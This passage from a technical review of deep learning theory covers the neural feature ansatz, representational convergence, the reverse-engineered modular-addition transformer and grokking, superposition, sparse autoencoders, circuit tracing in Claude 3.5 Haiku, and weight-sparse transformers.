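*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the two matrices for four classification tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The matrix G is also useful without a neural network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes kernel machines that learn modular arithmetic by repeatedly estimating G and reweighting their inputs with it.

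The relationship is exact in a simple case. A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = aᵀWx, so its gradient is Wᵀa for every input and G = WᵀaaᵀW. When the learning rate is very small, training conserves the difference WWᵀ − aaᵀ. If the difference starts at zero, aaᵀ always equals WWᵀ, and therefore

G = WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)².

This is the neural feature ansatz with α = ½. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove that α is 1/L for a linear network with L layers. They also construct nonlinear networks that violate the ansatz while fitting their training data arbitrarily well. The ansatz is therefore a strong tendency in real networks but not a general theorem. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative for networks trained with weight decay. At the end of such training, the decay exactly balances the gradient of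 the loss, and this balance determines WᵀW for any layer.

The ansatz comes closer to describing structured computation than the other laws in this section. μP is the same for a network that responds to the first input number and one that responds to the second, but G differs because its large entry is in a different place. G therefore identifies the inputs a network uses, and a full account of the network's steps has to begin with them.

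The matrix G shows which inputs a network depends on, but not how the network combines them. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and one network computes x₁x₂ while another computes ½(x₁² + x₂²). Their gradients with respect to the first two inputs are (x₂, x₁) and (x₁, x₂), and all their other gradients are zero. In both cases G has ones in the first two diagonal places and zeros everywhere else, so it correctly identifies the inputs but does not distinguish multiplying them from adding their squares. The ansatz relates two properties of a finished network, so it does not predict which inputs training will select unless someone can estimate G from the data first.

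### A phase diagram of language models

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, published in November 2026, Zhuo-Yang Song and colleagues summarise each layer of a language model with two numbers. They ran every model on the same 96 long documents, made up of equal numbers of books, scientific papers and government reports. For a given document and layer, let δ be the difference between the document's average token vector and the average over the other documents. Let C be the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document. The two coordinates are

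u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first, document distinguishability, compares the distance between a document and the rest with the spread of its own tokens. The second, document dimension, is the effective number of directions in which the tokens vary. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d_C is k.

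A document traces a path across the plane of u and d_C as it passes through the layers. Song and colleagues made 156 untrained runs by replacing the weights inside the blocks of existing models with random numbers of different sizes. In 58 runs, most of the deep-layer points lay in a collapse region, where the tokens of a document are nearly alike. In 90 runs, most lay in a noise region, where documents are hard to tell apart. These two outcomes are consistent with rank collapse and entropy collapse at initialisation. In the other eight runs, most lay in the central region where trained models settle.

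The eight trained models came from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite. All entered the central region early, typically after about a tenth of their layers, and stayed there. They settled around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, although their vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. They typically differed from the group's centre by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 2 to 24 for groups of untrained runs with the same initialisation scheme.

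The trained models fall inside the region, as expected, because Song and colleagues drew its boundary from these same networks. Their closeness to one another is more striking, but five of the eight are versions of Qwen. A ninth model, Pythia-1.4B, settled at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, though these numbers are not directly comparable with the others because its documents had to be much shorter.

Position alone also does not distinguish trained from untrained networks. Before training, 89% of Pythia's deep-layer points were already in the central region, but they were moving through it steadily in one direction from layer to layer. The share fell to almost zero early in training, then jumped to a large majority between steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues therefore also fitted an equation for the average movement from one layer to the next. Near the centre of the region, the layers of trained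 models tend to bring the paths together, while in untrained networks the paths separate along one direction, towards collapse at one end and noise at the other.

If more models fall in the same small region, training must produce a common geometry that depends little on the company, the training text or the details of the architecture. Theorists could then look for one explanation of that geometry for all the models, and engineers might treat a departure from it as a warning that a training run has gone wrong. But the closer together the models are, the less their positions can explain how they differ. The eight models included Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the two coordinates are too similar for these models to explain why the larger one can do things the smaller one cannot. The coordinates also stay the same when the vectors are rotated, like the inner products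 in the work on μP, so they do not identify what the vectors represent.

### Representational convergence

Comparing models on individual inputs tests their similarity in more detail. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. Simon and colleagues count such similarities among the universal phenomena that give them hope for a simple theory.

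To test the hypothesis, researchers give a set of photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. The two models' vectors have different dimensions, so researchers compare the relationships among the items within each model. Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items.

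Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher on such measures even when their representations are no more alike. Even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, and it grows with their width when the number of items is fixed. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions, recomputing the scores, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, and measured how closely each score followed the language model's capability.

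| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other. This is a weaker claim than agreement on the overall geometry, for which the paper proposing the hypothesis found little evidence.

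Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers that use more directions, so correcting the best match over all layers can penalise larger models too heavily. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

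Neighbour overlap has a similar problem. Another 2026 study found that it collapses on much larger sets of items if the number of neighbours stays at ten. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among a million items than among a thousand. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures shared global structure by linking all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counting the links that two models share. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap.

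Even perfect agreement on all of these measures would not show that two systems perform the same computation. A program could look up each test photograph in a table and return the vector that a trained network had produced for it. The program and the network would receive the highest possible score on every measure, but the program would contain none of the steps the network used to turn pixels into that vector.

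## An explained example: a network that adds modulo 113

For a few small networks, researchers have recovered the steps of the computation. The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its procedure from its weights. This kind of reverse-engineering is called mechanistic interpretability. Later researchers have filled gaps in the account and disputed parts of it.

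### The task and the algorithm

The network receives three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. For 100 and 20, the correct output is 7. Each token starts with a random embedding, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It is a transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and a single block, which has four attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It has about 227,000 weights.

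The trained network treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Number a then sits at angle wa on a circle. Counting up by 113 always leads back to the same point, so adding angles drops multiples of 113, just as adding hours on a clock face drops multiples of 12. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
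2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc). They compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The last expression is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results.

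A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At k = 1, the number 3 is at about 154° and 6 is at about 309°. Their sum is 463°, or 103° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The candidates score as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1/6 |
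| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1/6 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −1/6 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. Which wrong answers these are depends on the frequency, so averaging over several frequencies lowers all their scores relative to the right answer's.

With 113 candidates the problem is worse. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35, and its average over the five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues is about 0.28. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their theorem implies that with four random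 frequencies there is at least a 50% chance that every wrong candidate scores below the correct one by more than 10% of the maximum score.

### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embedding into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

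They then examined the matrix that connects the 512 neurons to the 113 output scores. They could approximate it using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55% of its size. If the account is right, the neurons' activations along these directions should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Those functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in those activations. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a variable that activations represent in this way.

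The second step requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the content of a token by a weight that depends on both tokens. In two of the four heads, the weights and the content followed waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger.

Such patterns could exist without affecting the output, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its loss on the test pairs. Before the alterations, this loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

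| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency each | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten key directions of the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without its ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything except those directions improves the network, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. Four more networks that differed only in their random seeds used the same algorithm at other frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one of them.

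### Grokking

Networks trained on this task generalise only some time after they fit the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delay, called grokking, in 2022. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 steps but kept failing on the other pairs. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it during the delay, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on them. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The circuit, the set of connected parts that performs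 the addition, was therefore forming before the test score improved. The test score improved suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Weight decay favours the general method because memorising more pairs takes larger weights, whereas the trigonometric solution needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Without regularisation, the networks never generalised. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, they generalised without a delay. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the networks would suddenly generalise.

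He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a slightly different account for a two-layer network without attention in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The weights kept growing during the first drop in test loss, so fitting the data and weight decay both influenced training at that stage. Weight decay dominated only later. The cause of grokking remains under debate, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives a different explanation.

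### How the neurons combine the waves

Nanda and colleagues established what enters and leaves the feed-forward layer, but not how its neurons compute the output from the input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a related transformer that adds modulo 59 and has constant attention weights.

In that network, each neuron mostly responds to one frequency and has its own phase φ, a shift of the wave. Its input is proportional to

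cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The sum a + b is now present, but at half the required angle. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is roughly cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the phase. The factor containing a − b is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so it can wait. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

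∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. ReLU cuts off the lower half of each wave, and the remaining bumps contain a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights select that component, and the others cancel. The layer therefore works like the schoolbook method of finding an area by adding up rectangles, with one neuron per rectangle.

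At the network's four main frequencies, the error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues could guarantee only upper bounds of 48% to 70% from the weights alone, without running every input. They use such guarantees to measure how complete an explanation is. They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in those networks the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

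He and colleagues tested the role of ReLU by replacing it after training. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and only the |x| part produces the doubled frequency. With |x| or x² in place of ReLU, their network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is what random guessing among 23 candidates would give. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the two inputs need not share a phase. If each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, and its output phase is their sum, a wide enough ReLU network almost certainly adds correctly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the separate question of why training produces these waves.

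These results don't fully explain the original network, whose attention heads also multiply. Nanda and colleagues found no good single-frequency formulas for the other 79 neurons.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can solve this task perfectly in different ways. They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the positions of a and b on the circle instead of adding their angles. The result is the midpoint of the line between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the answer, and the network has to find which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily supply. The score for candidate c is

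|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. In the modulo-7 example, where a and b are 3 and 6, it is 0.22 at k = 1, 0.90 at k = 2 and 0.62 at k = 3. Averaged over all three, the Pizza gives the right answer a score of 0.58, compared with 1 for the Clock. The next-highest score is 0.07, for both 5 and 6. These are twice 6 and twice 3 modulo 7, and He and colleagues prove that false peaks always appear at 2a and 2b when the neurons square their inputs.

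Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, on two measures. Gradient symmetry measures whether the scores respond similarly to small changes in the two embeddings. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends only on a − b, and near 1 if a − b has little effect on it.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
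|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. A larger share of ordinary attention favoured the Clock, but wider networks needed more of it to learn the Clock. At a width of 1,024, even a network with fully ordinary attention learned the Pizza, though it took several tries to get one that did. The Clock and the Pizza are not the only possibilities. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles at all, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained.

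The distinction between the two algorithms has since become less clear. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete scores of their supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The neurons also carried weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which compensated for the Pizza algorithm's weakness when a and b are nearly opposite.

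McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the network finds the candidate common to all the groups. They compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the original networks of Zhong and colleagues and found that, with both kinds of attention, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, as expected from the Pizza. But their measurements still show a large difference in gradient symmetry between the two kinds, and they report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain the product term that the Clock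 requires. A third design, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, keeps the two angles separate and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and count all three designs as one family.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail the definition of an algorithm should include. The networks give identical answers to all 3,481 questions, and at the most abstract level they may all do the same thing, but they differ in which quantities they compute and in what order.

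### What coarse theory predicts for these networks

The modulo-113 network has only one block, with skip connections, so signal propagation theory gives little reason to expect vanishing signals or gradients. If the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.001 at width 128, the corresponding rate under μP is 0.00025 at width 512.

Neither calculation uses the labels. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues but changed the task from addition to multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero.

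| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Initial signal sizes | same | same |
| μP learning rate at width 512 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Training pairs memorised by | about step 1,400 | about step 500 |
| Test loss drops sharply | steps 9,400–14,000 | steps 9,000–14,000 |
| Correct output for 3 and 6 | 9 | 18 |

Memorisation appears faster for multiplication, though the two teams may have judged differently when it ended. Nobody could tell from the curves that one network adds and the other multiplies, and a more exact law for the delay would not help much. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) offers such a law, and its experiments cover addition, multiplication and a task about odd and even counts.

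The Clock and the Pizza are harder to separate because they compute the same function. Signal propagation theory can predict a difference between the two transformers of Zhong and colleagues before training. Constant attention adds the two tokens' vectors, while ordinary attention starts out roughly averaging them, so its output is about half as large. But rescaling one weight matrix would cancel this difference, and the theory does not connect the difference to either algorithm. At width 1,024, the theory also makes the same prediction for the run that produced a Pizza and the earlier runs that did not.

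Width was one of the factors that affected whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza, so a network scaled up with μP may keep a suitable learning rate but learn a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 at every width, so it is unknown whether width would still affect the choice of algorithm under μP.

The loss cannot be used to determine which algorithm a network uses, because it can be changed without changing the algorithm. Because both transformers always give the right answer the highest score, multiplying all of either network's scores by a positive constant can move its loss to any value between zero and 4.08, the loss from guessing among 59 candidates, without changing its answers. A Clock and a Pizza can thus be given the same loss. Even without this adjustment, the five networks of Nanda and colleagues had similar losses, between 2.05 × 10⁻⁷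 and 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, although they used different frequencies.

Comparing activations directly is an unreliable substitute. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which still starts from the trigonometric account, measured linear CKA between networks that add modulo 31. Networks that differed only in their seeds scored 0.57, lower than the 0.69 for networks trained with two different learning rules.

Gradient symmetry, a single number averaged over many inputs, separates the two transformers. Zhong and colleagues chose it because they knew the Clock's formula, which treats the two embeddings differently, and had noticed that one of their networks treated them the same.

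## How much of a large language model's computation has been explained

Nobody has explained a whole large language model. These models have billions of weights and do many kinds of tasks, whereas the transformer that adds modulo 113 is tiny and does only one. Researchers have explained parts of particular behaviours, such as how one model completes a sentence about the capital of Texas. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

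### More features than neurons

The simplest way to interpret a language model, finding out what each neuron responds to, usually fails because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for this is superposition, mentioned above as a possible cause of scaling laws. As in the previous section, a feature is a variable that activations represent, such as whether a text is in French.

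Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero, as a ReLU does.

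| Feature values | Activation vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. Two features active together are each recovered at half their size, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the first neuron has the value −0.5, either the second or the third feature could be active, and telling which requires the other neuron's value.

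Wider layers have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The squared overlap (dot product) of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so in 4,096 dimensions the overlap is typically about 0.016. A standard probability bound guarantees room for about 28,000 directions with all overlaps below 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, and for about 70 billion in 10,000 dimensions. If 40 features are active with value 1, their overlaps with another feature's direction mostly cancel, adding an error of about √(40/4,096), or 0.1, to that feature's reading. If all 40 overlaps had the same sign, the error would be about 0.6.

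*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a single linear readout works for every combination of k active features only if the width grows nearly as k². A method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. A network can therefore represent a feature that a linear test fails to detect.

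However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. People can also see patterns that mean little. In a 2021 study cited in the same survey, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons.

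### Computing in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues studied a simple case in 2024, where a layer receives yes-or-no features and has to compute, for every pair, whether both are present. They connected each ReLU neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gave it a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B then indicates whether those two inputs are both present. Other inputs can also activate these neurons, but rarely do when few inputs are present at once.

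For d inputs that each have their own coordinate, the number of neurons this takes grows only as the eighth power of log d. But for a million inputs, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for real networks.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. It applies to architectures that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ such pairs, given the right weights. Specifying one list takes about m′ log m′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each and a fixed precision per weight, its weights hold about n² bits, so it can compute at most about n²/log n new features. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100,000 features for n = 1,000. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can represent, without having to compute them, grows exponentially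 with n. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons than the limit implies.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two constructions in which deep networks imitate sparse logical circuits. In the scheme of Hänni and colleagues, a network of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^(3/2). Adler and Shavit come close to d² by rounding the features to clean values after every stage.

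There is less evidence that training finds such solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a series of experiments. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It beat a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the network's random embedding had mixed the inputs into the targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on targets without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned a shared code in which each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

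The training objective can determine whether a network computes in superposition, but a successful readout isn't enough to show that it does. Hänni and colleagues showed that every pair can be read off even from a wide layer with suitable random weights. A low average error can also be misleading. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can have an expected share of wrong outputs below 10⁻²¹ and still get at least one output wrong on most inputs, if the number of outputs is vast enough.

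### Sparse autoencoders

In the examples so far, the theorist chose the directions. In a trained language model they are unknown, and researchers most often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the model's activations:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors h at one layer.
2. Turn each vector into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ).
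3. Reconstruct the activations from the list, ĥ = W_d f + b_d.
4. Train the weights to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero.
5. Treat each column of W_d as the direction of a possible feature, and describe it by reading the texts on which its entry in f is active.

Some versions replace the penalty in step 4 with a rule that keeps only the largest entries of f.

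A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations always loses some information. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the activations of a single layer, GPT-4 performed no better than it would have after 10% of its pretraining.

The directions a sparse autoencoder finds can also differ from the ones the model uses. The autoencoder may split one feature into several, and two training runs can produce different sets of directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues let the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions are the ones the model uses.

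### Circuit tracing

A list of features gives at best the intermediate variables of a computation. The steps between them are harder to recover, because each sparse autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. Researchers can then follow connections between a few active units instead of thousands of neurons.

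Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on this idea and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the feed-forward layers together. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
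2. Run the original model on one prompt, copy its attention weights, and treat them as fixed numbers.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, add the difference as an "error node", so that the replacement matches the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature on later features and on the output, draw the effects as a graph, and remove the weak ones.
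5. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
6. Test the graph by changing the features inside the original model.

The model correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a second group of features that promote the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the direct route and the two-step route.

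Lindsey and colleagues then changed the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it produced something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a version of the sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model, a commercial one, performs a small structured computation in which it represents the state as an intermediate variable and combines it with the request for a capital.

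Researchers examined how a language model wrote rhyming couplets and found that, in about half of the poems, features for possible rhyme words were active before the second line began. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also found that the model used separate circuits in addition problems to compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, reports that several groups have since rebuilt the researchers' method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

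### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a share of the prompts they chose, not of the model's computation, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The error nodes contain whatever the 30 million features failed to reproduce. Nobody can label an error node, and its contents change from one prompt to the next. If much of the influence on an answer passes through these nodes, the graph leaves that influence unexplained. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads gave weight to the position it came from.

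The transcoder may also reach the right output by steps that the original model does not use. The interventions reduce this risk, but they hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Within those layers, the direct effects are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effects on the model's final output.

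A newer Anthropic method covers more prompts but gives less detail about the steps of the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, the lens measures how a small change in the activations hₗ affects the final activations at the same and later positions, then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix Jₗ. Multiplying hₗ by Jₗ and then applying the model's unembedding layer gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make more likely, now or later in the text.

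When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list although they were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When these word-like representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features, however, are not among these representations. The lens also works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single token, its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable, and it replaces all the later layers with one average matrix. It can therefore suggest which intermediate variables are present, but it doesn't show how the model computes them.

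### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid overlapping features by training models that are easier to interpret from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

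They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform it while all the other parts were fixed at their average activations. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

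The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark.

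A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. The model did fail this way on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list produced the opposite error. A model's average loss on Python code does not reveal either weakness.

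Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted each by hand in about a day. Making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits easier to interpret, but it raises the loss if the model's size is fixed, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

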